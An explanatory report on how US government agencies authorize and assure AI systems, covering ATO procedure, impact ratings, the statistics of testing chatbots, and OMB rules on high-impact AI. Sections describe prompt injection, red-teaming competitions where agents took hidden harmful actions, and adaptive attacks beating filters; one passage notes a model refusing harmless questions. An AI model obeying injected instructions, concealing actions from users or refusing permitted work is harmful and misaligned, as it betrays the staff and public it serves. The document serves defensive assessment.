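# Security assurance for AI systems bought and deployed by government agencies

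## How a government agency buys and approves a computer system

Security assurance means building confidence, justified by evidence, that a computer system will do what its users require and will resist attack. Governments do this before they let a system handle public records or public money. In the United States, a named senior official, called the authorizing official, reads the evidence and decides whether the agency can accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. If so, the official signs an authorization to operate (ATO), which an agency must have before it may run a system.

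This routine developed around payroll databases, case files and websites, software whose correct behavior someone can specify in advance and then check. Agencies now use it for artificial intelligence too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in executive-branch documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the same departments.

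### A chatbot for agency staff

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that helps its employees draft letters and look up internal rules. The idea starts in a program office, the part of the agency that runs a service and holds a budget for it. The program office writes down how many employees will use the chatbot, which tasks they will use it for, and what kinds of records they will paste into it. The records matter most for security because they determine how much protection the system must have.

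The request then goes to a contracting officer, who can legally commit the government to a contract. The officer turns it into a solicitation, which invites companies to bid and sets out the terms they would have to accept. It helps to involve security and privacy staff at this stage, because requirements left out of the solicitation are expensive to add later. Some of the terms are specific to AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a set that contracting staff can use immediately, before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

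Companies bid, the program office helps judge the bids, and the contracting officer awards the contract after weighing price, terms and each company's ability to deliver. The agency has now bought the right to use a product such as a chatbot, but still has no permission to run it, because the contracting officer has no authority to accept a security risk for the agency.

Security staff then take over. The system owner, the manager responsible for the chatbot day to day, writes a security plan describing how the agency and the vendor protect it. An assessor checks whether those protections exist and work. If the chatbot runs in the vendor's cloud, much of this evidence may already be available from FedRAMP, the US program that certifies the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. FedRAMP (2026) defines its certification package as the essential information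 an agency can use to determine whether to authorize a system, so the agency still makes that decision.

The authorizing official receives a standard set of documents. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the security standards for civilian agencies.) The official can approve or deny. The guidance that CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces from NIST's catalog describes the approval as a management decision that explicitly accepts risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. Under this guidance, the person who signs should oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the mission it supports. This makes sense because such a person is affected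 both by a breach and by going without the tool, while a pure security specialist might be affected only by a breach. The guidance also treats authorization as a federal responsibility, so an agency cannot hand the decision to the vendor.

After the approval is signed, employees get accounts and start using the chatbot. Security staff monitor the logs, the system owner tracks changes, and the program office learns whether the chatbot is useful.

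### The law, the framework and the catalog

Agencies' legal duty to secure their information and systems comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section makes the head of each agency responsible for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The duty also covers information that others hold for the agency and systems that contractors operate for it, so it applies equally whether an agency buys a chatbot or builds one.

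Agency heads delegate the daily work to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior information security officer whose primary duty is security. The agency must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year. It must also undergo a yearly independent evaluation, for which the inspector general is responsible if the agency has one. Congress assigned oversight of this work to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets spending and management policy for agencies.

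FISMA leaves the method to standards and guidelines. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), or SP 800-37, describes the method in seven steps. The table below follows the short descriptions in NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) and applies each step to the staff chatbot.

| Step | What the agency does | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
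| Prepare | Gets ready to manage security and privacy risk | Names the system owner and authorizing official; decides which parts count as "the system" |
| Categorize | Rates the system and its information by the impact of a loss | Rates the records that employees will paste in |
| Select | Chooses controls from the SP 800-53 catalog | Starts from the standard set for that rating and adjusts it |
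| Implement | Puts the controls in place and documents them | Sets up accounts, access limits and logging with the vendor |
| Assess | Checks that the controls exist, work and produce the desired results | Tests logins, permissions and logs |
| Authorize | Has a senior official make a risk-based decision | Obtains a signature or a refusal |
| Monitor | Watches the controls and the risks continuously | Reviews logs, new weaknesses and vendor changes |

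An agency usually follows these steps in order the first time it takes a system through the process, but later events can require it to go back to an earlier step. NIST describes the framework as suitable for any type of system or technology, so agencies could apply it to AI without waiting for a new law. National security systems follow separate rules.

A security control is a required safeguard, such as a limit on who can log in or a rule about what the system must record. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control) in the catalog, SP 800-53, grouped into 20 families. The access control family has 131, and awareness and training has 15. Agencies start from only part of the catalog. NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and a privacy baseline that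 applies at every impact level. The *Baseline coverage heat map* from cyber.trackr.live counts 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high.

So far, very little of this is specific to AI. NIST describes the catalog as a way to manage risk to AI with methods similar to those for any type of software. It plans to add "overlays", versions of the control set adjusted for particular kinds of system. Separate overlays would cover chatbots and other assistants, predictive models, AI developers, and AI agents (AI systems that take actions through other software). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), last updated in October, still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The overlay for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, comes third in the release order that NIST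 (2026) proposed in January. For now, the agency with the staff chatbot has to work out for itself how the general controls apply to a language model.

### Low, moderate and high

The agency chooses controls based on a rating from FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which covers three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees information without permission, integrity when someone alters or destroys it without permission, and availability when people cannot reach the information or the system when they need it. For each kind of loss, the agency rates the potential harm to its operations, its assets or individuals as low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

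*Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) explains those adjectives, which would be hard to apply on their own. At low impact, the agency can still perform its primary functions, but noticeably less well, and any harm to people is minor. At moderate impact, it performs them significantly less well, and people may come to significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury. At high impact, the agency cannot perform one or more of its primary functions, the financial loss is major, or people may die.

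Radack gives the example of a system that an agency uses for acquisitions. It holds sensitive contract information, which the agency rates moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. It also holds routine administrative information, rated low on all three. The system takes the higher rating in each category, so its ratings match those of the contract information. The highest of its three ratings sets the overall impact level, which is moderate, so this system would start from the moderate baseline.

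The staff chatbot would get the same result if employees pasted in the same contract information. If the program office had promised to keep such records out, the chatbot might have been rated low and started from 149 controls instead of 287. That promise is harder to keep for a chatbot than for a database, whose fields largely determine what kinds of information it will hold. Employees can type anything into a chat window, so the rating depends on a prediction about how they will behave.

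### Three questions that people confuse

An official told that a chatbot "has been approved" may take this to mean that its infrastructure is secure, that its answers are correct, or that the agency has judged a particular use of it acceptable, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The ATO deals mainly with the security of the infrastructure. A chatbot could pass a thorough assessment of its logins, encryption and logs and still give staff wrong answers about leave. For example, it might give an employee the wrong number of days that a colleague may carry into next year, even though nobody broke in or altered a record and the service was running. Radack defines a loss of integrity as unauthorized modification or destruction, so the wrong answer does not count as one, although it might in ordinary speech.

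Security and correctness overlap in one case, an attack called prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. The employee may see only a wrong answer, even though an attacker caused it. An assessor who checks the infrastructure but never tries to mislead the model could miss this weakness.

Whether a use is acceptable depends on what the agency does with the output. The leave-policy chatbot may be harmless enough, but if staff start pasting in benefit applications and asking who qualifies, it could do much more harm to a member of the public, even though the software and its security controls have not changed. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the current policy memorandum for civilian agencies, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact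 AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or services. Under a footnote in the memorandum, accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorizing an information system and does not supersede it, so agencies need both.

The two decisions can also belong to different people. OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for the mission outcome accept the risk of the AI use. Each agency must also have a Chief AI Officer, who keeps the inventory of AI uses and oversees compliance. OMB defines the risks these officials consider as those that bear on whether a decision based on AI is effective, safe, fair and lawful. The definition excludes the privacy and security of the data that goes into a model, because other policies cover them.

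Correctness has the weakest requirements of the three. For high-impact uses, OMB requires testing before deployment, and an agency that cannot inspect the model must at least query it and observe the outputs. For other AI that agencies buy, the memorandum only encourages them to test and track performance "where practicable". An agency could therefore deploy an ordinary staff chatbot with a valid ATO and an acceptable purpose without anyone having to show that its answers are right.

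### How AI reaches an agency

The process best handles products that an agency sets out to buy, such as the staff chatbot. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026. Agencies could use them through ChatGPT Enterprise, a service that FedRAMP had already authorized. This kind of purchase falls under cloud certification, the contract, and the agency's own ATO. The official who signs should still ask which models the evidence covers, because a vendor can change the model without changing the product's name.

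A vendor can also add AI to software that the agency already has. For example, a word processor update might add a button that summarizes documents. There is no solicitation or new award, and the product already has its ATO. The agency ought to detect the new feature through change control, its procedure for reviewing alterations to an approved system. It is less clear whether OMB's policy covers the feature. The legal definition of "AI system" that OMB uses excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. However, the memorandum applies its requirements to any functionality that relies on AI, and its high-impact test depends on what the output is for. Using the button to tidy up meeting notes probably raises no issue under that policy, but it would be hard to argue that the policy does not apply if an officer relies on the same button to decide an asylum case.

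The agency or a contractor builds a custom system for one purpose, such as sorting incoming claims. All seven steps of the framework apply. The agency can write its own requirements and demand access to the code and test data, which gives it more evidence than it would get from an off-the-shelf service. This advantage shrinks if the developers build on a commercial language model, because the agency then depends on the model's vendor for facts about the part that produces the answers.

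A contractor's own use of AI is the hardest kind for an agency to detect. For example, a consultant might draft a study for the agency with a chatbot on a private subscription. FISMA still protects information that the consultant holds on the agency's behalf, and OMB's memorandum also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf. But no program office requested the chatbot, and no authorizing official has a record of it, so the agency depends on the contract to require disclosure and to restrict what the consultant may do with government data.

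## Why the behavior of an AI system cannot be fully specified

Suppose a human resources office needs a conventional program to calculate how much annual leave each employee may carry into next year. An analyst writes a requirement that the program shall carry over unused leave up to a limit of 30 days. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the employee's balance with 30 and keeps the smaller number. The team then records which line implements which requirement, a practice engineers call tracing, so that a reviewer can find the code from the rule or the rule from the code.

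A tester then chooses balances that could expose a mistake. A balance of 29 days should stay at 29, and balances of 30 and 31 should both become 30. The tester has little need to try 45, because the code can be seen to treat 45 the same way as 31. If the tests pass, the system owner signs a statement that the program meets the requirement. If an employee is later found to have a balance of 31 days, an engineer finds the line of code responsible, corrects it and reruns the tests.

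Most software is messier than this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that failures in complex programs come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A tester therefore cannot assume that a program which handles two cases will handle everything between them. But the tester still knows what counts as a failure. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification".

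### What a language model changes

The staff chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and produces answers word by word. If the chatbot is given the leave rules, the obvious requirement is that it shall answer questions about leave correctly. Nobody can turn that requirement into a complete list of cases, because employees can ask too many different questions. One might ask about a colleague who transferred from another agency in March, works three days a week and spent April on medical leave. Another might paste in a long email thread and type "so can she or not?" The leave handbook settles some of these questions, but experienced staff might disagree about others. There is also no single correct letter to compare with one the chatbot drafts.

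Tracing an LLM's answers to specific lines of code also fails. An LLM consists mostly of a huge set of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. For every question, the code that runs it does the same kind of arithmetic. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No line of that code contains the 30-day limit, so if the chatbot tells someone the limit is 35 days, an engineer has no faulty line to correct. She can reword the chatbot's instructions, give it the relevant page of the handbook or ask the developer to retrain the model, but any of these could also change its answers to other questions.

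The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A developer can remove most of this randomness, but a slight change in wording may still change the answer. The tester of the leave program could skip 45 days after trying 31, but a chatbot's correct answer about 31 days is only weak evidence that it will answer correctly about 45. It is not even conclusive evidence that the chatbot will answer the same question correctly again.

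The official who has to sign off on the leave program could rely on a requirement, the code that implements it and a test that covers the relevant cases. The main evidence about the chatbot's answers is how often they were right when somebody checked. An agency could avoid this problem by offering staff a menu of 200 questions with approved answers, but that would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

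### Asking the same question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary on tasks that people find easy. The researchers, all at Google, built 136 families of prompts for tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or putting a list in order. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change names, wording or layout while keeping the task equally hard. The researchers ran each of the 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models.

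The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency.

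Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Some of that gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions. An agency that compares products by their single-try scores could therefore greatly underestimate how much they will differ in use.

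Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. These two kinds of error call for different precautions. A tester who asks each question once can easily miss an intermittent error. A persistent error is easier to catch in testing, but an employee who doubts the answer and asks again will get the same wrong answer and may trust it more.

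The scores do not estimate how often a staff chatbot would be wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for a leave chatbot. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This kind of error does seem relevant to an agency. If an agency's leave rules differ from the usual ones in one respect, that difference is a good thing to test.

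### How much a clean test can show

If correctness is a matter of frequency, an agency can try to measure how often the chatbot is right. If the chance of a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question is p, the chance that the chatbot answers all n independent questions correctly is (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli used the same model for conventional software that receives a stream of inputs.

If the chatbot has a failure rate of p, the probability that it makes no mistakes in n questions is (1 − p)^n. When it does make no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which this probability equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the chatbot would get through all n questions without a mistake less than 5% of the time.

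| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong answers per million questions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

An agency with a large workforce might receive a million questions a year. If its chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure, the agency can say that the failure rate is probably under 1%, which still allows for up to 10,000 wrong answers a year. The real number may be far lower. A chatbot that errs once in 1,000 questions would pass all 300 tests about three times out of four, and would then look the same as one that never errs. If the chatbot gets one test wrong, the agency needs about 470 tests instead of 300 to support the same "under 1%" claim.

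Someone has to judge the answer to each test, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes much longer than running the program. If a human resources specialist needs two minutes per answer, 300 answers take ten hours and 30,000 take about six months of full-time work. An agency could use another model as the judge, as Kelly and colleagues did. A different model then checked the answers that the judge had marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right, or roughly 0.3% of all the answers in the study. An error of that size is tolerable if the agency wants to support a claim of "under 5%", but it is thirty times the failure rate that 30,000 tests would be meant to rule out. The check also could not find wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

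Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument. They concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. By this reasoning, an official who knows only that the chatbot answered 300 questions correctly should give even odds that it will get the next 300 right. The chance that it would answer a million questions over a year without an error would be about 3 in 10,000.

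Both 1993 papers were mainly about aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill people, which need far more testing. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years. A staff chatbot does not need such reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that statistical methods can support modest claims. An agency can afford the tests for a modest claim such as "under 1%".

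If a chatbot fails a test and the agency adjusts its instructions until it answers that question correctly, the count of clean tests should start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warned against counting earlier successes after a repair to conventional software, because the repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out was a long run without failures afterward. The warning applies even more strongly to an LLM, where a change to the instructions can affect every answer.

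### When real questions differ from test questions

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the questions that staff will ask. Asking a hundred questions three times each does not produce 300 independent tests. Repeating a question exposes intermittent errors in that answer but does not test the questions that were left out. Rewording a question is more useful, because Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. Security testers can also mistake repetition for coverage. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that a larger set of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times.

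It is hard to make tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. They saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose that 90% of leave questions are routine and the chatbot gets 0.1% of those wrong, while the other 10% are unusual and it gets 10% of those wrong. The human resources office tests it with 300 questions, all routine. The chatbot will probably answer every one correctly, and the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The true failure rate across all questions is 1.09%. If the agency then reorganizes and the share of unusual questions rises to 30%, the failure rate rises to about 3.1%, even though the chatbot and its test results have not changed.

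Taking test questions from the logs of a trial period would help the agency, but trial users are often volunteers, and people ask different things once they have learned what a chatbot can do. The vendor's configuration of the model also matters. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the 16-answer measure when it used a lot of reasoning and 63.1% when it used little. On arithmetic and similar tasks, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An agency that tests a model at a high-reasoning setting and then runs it at a low-reasoning one has effectively tested a different system.

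The rule is useless against an attacker because it concerns how often ordinary questions go wrong, and an attacker does not ask ordinary questions. Suppose that one message in a million would make the chatbot reveal a confidential record. Staff asking about leave might use it for a year without sending that message. Someone who wants the record can keep trying different messages, learn from the failures and reuse whatever works.

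### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in what a model reads. The name recalls SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. (SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database.) In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads even experienced security staff.

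SQL injection works when a carelessly written program inserts a user's text directly into a database command. An attacker types part of a command where a name should go, and the database runs it. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command separately from the user's text, so the database treats whatever the attacker types as data. A programmer can write this remedy down as a requirement, and a reviewer can find the code that implements it, without either having to guess what the next attacker will type.

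LLMs do not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the text of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores applicants' CVs. An applicant can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it. Developers try to prevent this by training models to give priority to the real instructions, marking outside text as data, or adding a filter that looks for attacks. In his view, all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently have one.

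David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. This is an expert's cautiously worded judgment about how current models work, but it directly affects anyone who signs an authorization. He advises risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and to be wary of vendors who promise to "stop" it. He recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can reach, so that a successful attack does less damage. If the agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job.

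### How well defenses hold up

Large public competitions provide some of the best evidence on how well models resist determined attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on AI agents running on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios in the later competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

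Participants breached every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the 0.5% rate, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of weaknesses to exploit during the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues caution that the rates come from participants who could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually would not. Participants also spread their efforts unevenly. Still, the differences between models can help an agency choose between them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that helped with the analysis, makes this point about the same data in *Insights into AI Agent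 Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It also found that more capable models were not uniformly more secure, so buying the most capable model is a poor substitute for checking its security.

A defense that blocks known attacks can still fail when the attacker adapts to it. Many developers test a defense only against a fixed list of known attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defenses under fixed attacks and under attacks that changed in response to the defense. On one small model, a filter built to detect prompt injection blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on another small model, where the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Both models are much weaker than those an agency would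 buy now, so the percentages will not apply to current systems. The gap matters more for assurance, because a vendor that reports "100% blocked" may have tested only fixed attacks.

*AutoDojo* also reports that some defenses still gave protection against adaptive attacks, especially those that work at the level of the whole system instead of trying to recognize malicious text. This fits David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model.

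Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reported that attackers failed against Anthropic's Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With no successful attacks in 129 browser tests, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at about 2.3%, and that bound holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

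An official should ask where a figure comes from, as tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, show. VentureBeat, drawing on test results Anthropic published in February 2026, reported that an attack on the model failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone who saw only the coding result could have put the upper bound on the attack's success rate at 1.5%, which would have been badly wrong for the same model in a different product.

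By November 2026, researchers were using teams of AI agents that searched for attacks and shared notes on what worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust and capable models were still vulnerable to prompt injection from the strongest of these teams. An agency therefore has reason to expect fewer successful attacks on a newer model, but it cannot yet assume there will be none.

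### People and conventional software are fallible too

An agency official could object that none of this is unusual. Nobody can write a full specification of a human resources adviser, and advisers give wrong answers, contradict one another and fall for fraudulent emails. Agencies also run large software systems that no one fully understands. On this view, it would be unfair to demand more of a chatbot than of an agency's staff and other software.

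The objection is largely right about average accuracy. Kelly and colleagues had people solve the original prompts from their 136 families without calculators or other tools, and people got 90.8% right. The five best models scored higher on single tries across all the prompts. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers had dropped prompts that fewer than three out of four people could solve. People are also inconsistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about their values around 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for one model and 100% for eight others. Those questions asked for opinions, so the result shows only that models can be more consistent than people, and they could still be consistently wrong.

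Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if human surgeons fail fairly often at a task, a moderately dependable robot surgeon could reduce the risk, even though nobody could show that it was extremely reliable. By the same logic, an agency should compare the chatbot with how employees get answers today, which may involve waiting two days for an email or asking a nearby colleague.

The objection also has some support from conventional safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini described how the standard for civil airliner software set no numerical limit on errors, because the available methods could not give results that deserved enough confidence. Certification relied instead on good development practice and documentation, so passengers have long flown on software whose failure rate no one has demonstrated by testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a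 standard that, for much the same reason, offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data.

The comparison with people is weaker for how errors spread. If one of fifty advisers misunderstands the rules for part-time staff, she misleads only the people who ask her, and a colleague may correct her. A chatbot with a persistent error can mislead everyone who asks that question. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than it might seem to, because models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. If their failures were independent, two models that each failed on 1% of questions would both fail on only 1 in 10,000. But in one family of four prompts that Kelly and colleagues examined, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while they had little trouble with the other three. Littlewood and Strigini explained the same pattern in programs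 written by separate teams. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Supervisors' experience with human mistakes may also mislead them. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did worst at tasks such as counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest. A manager who checks the chatbot's work where a new employee would struggle could be checking the wrong tasks.

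Attackers also fool people with fraudulent emails every day. An attacker who tricks one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or may report the email, whereas every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Another advantage of conventional software is that engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof. NASA's researchers argued that when a system needs more reliability than anyone can measure, developers must use formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying a program and proving that it meets the specification. Someone has to write that specification first, which is easy for the leave program. Nobody knows how to write one for "give a helpful and correct answer to whatever the employee asks", although an agency can still specify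 the parts around the model, such as who may log in and which records the chatbot can open.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry's guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Where a plant needed more safety than that, designers had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. An agency can treat a chatbot the same way, by assuming that it will sometimes be wrong or be manipulated by an attacker and asking what else would catch the mistake. If the chatbot tells an employee that she can carry over 35 days of leave, the leave program will still apply the 30-day limit. But if the agency lets an AI agent change leave balances directly in the database, the leave program can no longer catch the mistake.

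## Deciding which uses need extra safeguards

Independent review, thorough testing and an appeals process cost money and take time, so agencies reserve them for uses of AI that could seriously harm someone. Before deploying a system, an agency therefore has to classify the planned use, separately from the system's security rating. The classification applies to the use, not the product, so two offices that license the same chatbot can reach different results.

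### The American definition

In the United States, the test comes from OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI, issued on April 3, 2025 and usually known by its number, M-25-21. The full definition covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
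- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers people's ability to apply for government benefits, decisions on eligibility, and fraud detection. Others include hiring and firing federal employees, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, and assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

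To rebut the presumption, an official writes to the agency's Chief AI Officer to explain why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time, and OMB can ask to see the determination, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

Most of these decisions depend on the words "principal basis", which OMB does not define, although "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have several. Read literally, the list of categories covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so the presumption would apply only after the agency had decided whether the AI was a principal basis, which is the hardest question. The more natural reading, which makes the list useful, is that a use in a listed category counts as high-impact until an official documents otherwise.

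### What a high-impact use requires

OMB requires seven practices for every high-impact use. The right-hand column below applies them to a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits.

| Practice | What the agency must do | For a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks | Try questions from many kinds of household |
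| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights | Compare the chatbot with the existing phone line |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use | Review a sample of conversations |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | Show caseworkers the chatbot's common errors |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe | Let staff switch the chatbot off |
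| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let an applicant ask a person to check |
| Feedback | Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate | Add a "this answer was wrong" button |

The impact assessment brings much of this evidence together. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

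President Biden's administration had similar rules. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two sets and finds that most of the practices survived. However, OMB removed people's ability to opt out of AI decisions and replaced a duty to notify the public in plain language with looser wording about consultation.

Agencies had one year, until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year.

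Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Participants should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB does not specify how small or short a pilot must be.

### What agencies reported

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also asks them for information about waivers. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

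The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec calculated a 105% increase from 2024. The think tank Brookings calculated 69% in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), apparently because it started from a higher 2024 total. Neither figure is a good measure of how much AI use grew. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

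Agencies classified 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most. Among the high-impact uses already in operation, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from a blank field whether the safeguard is missing or just unreported.

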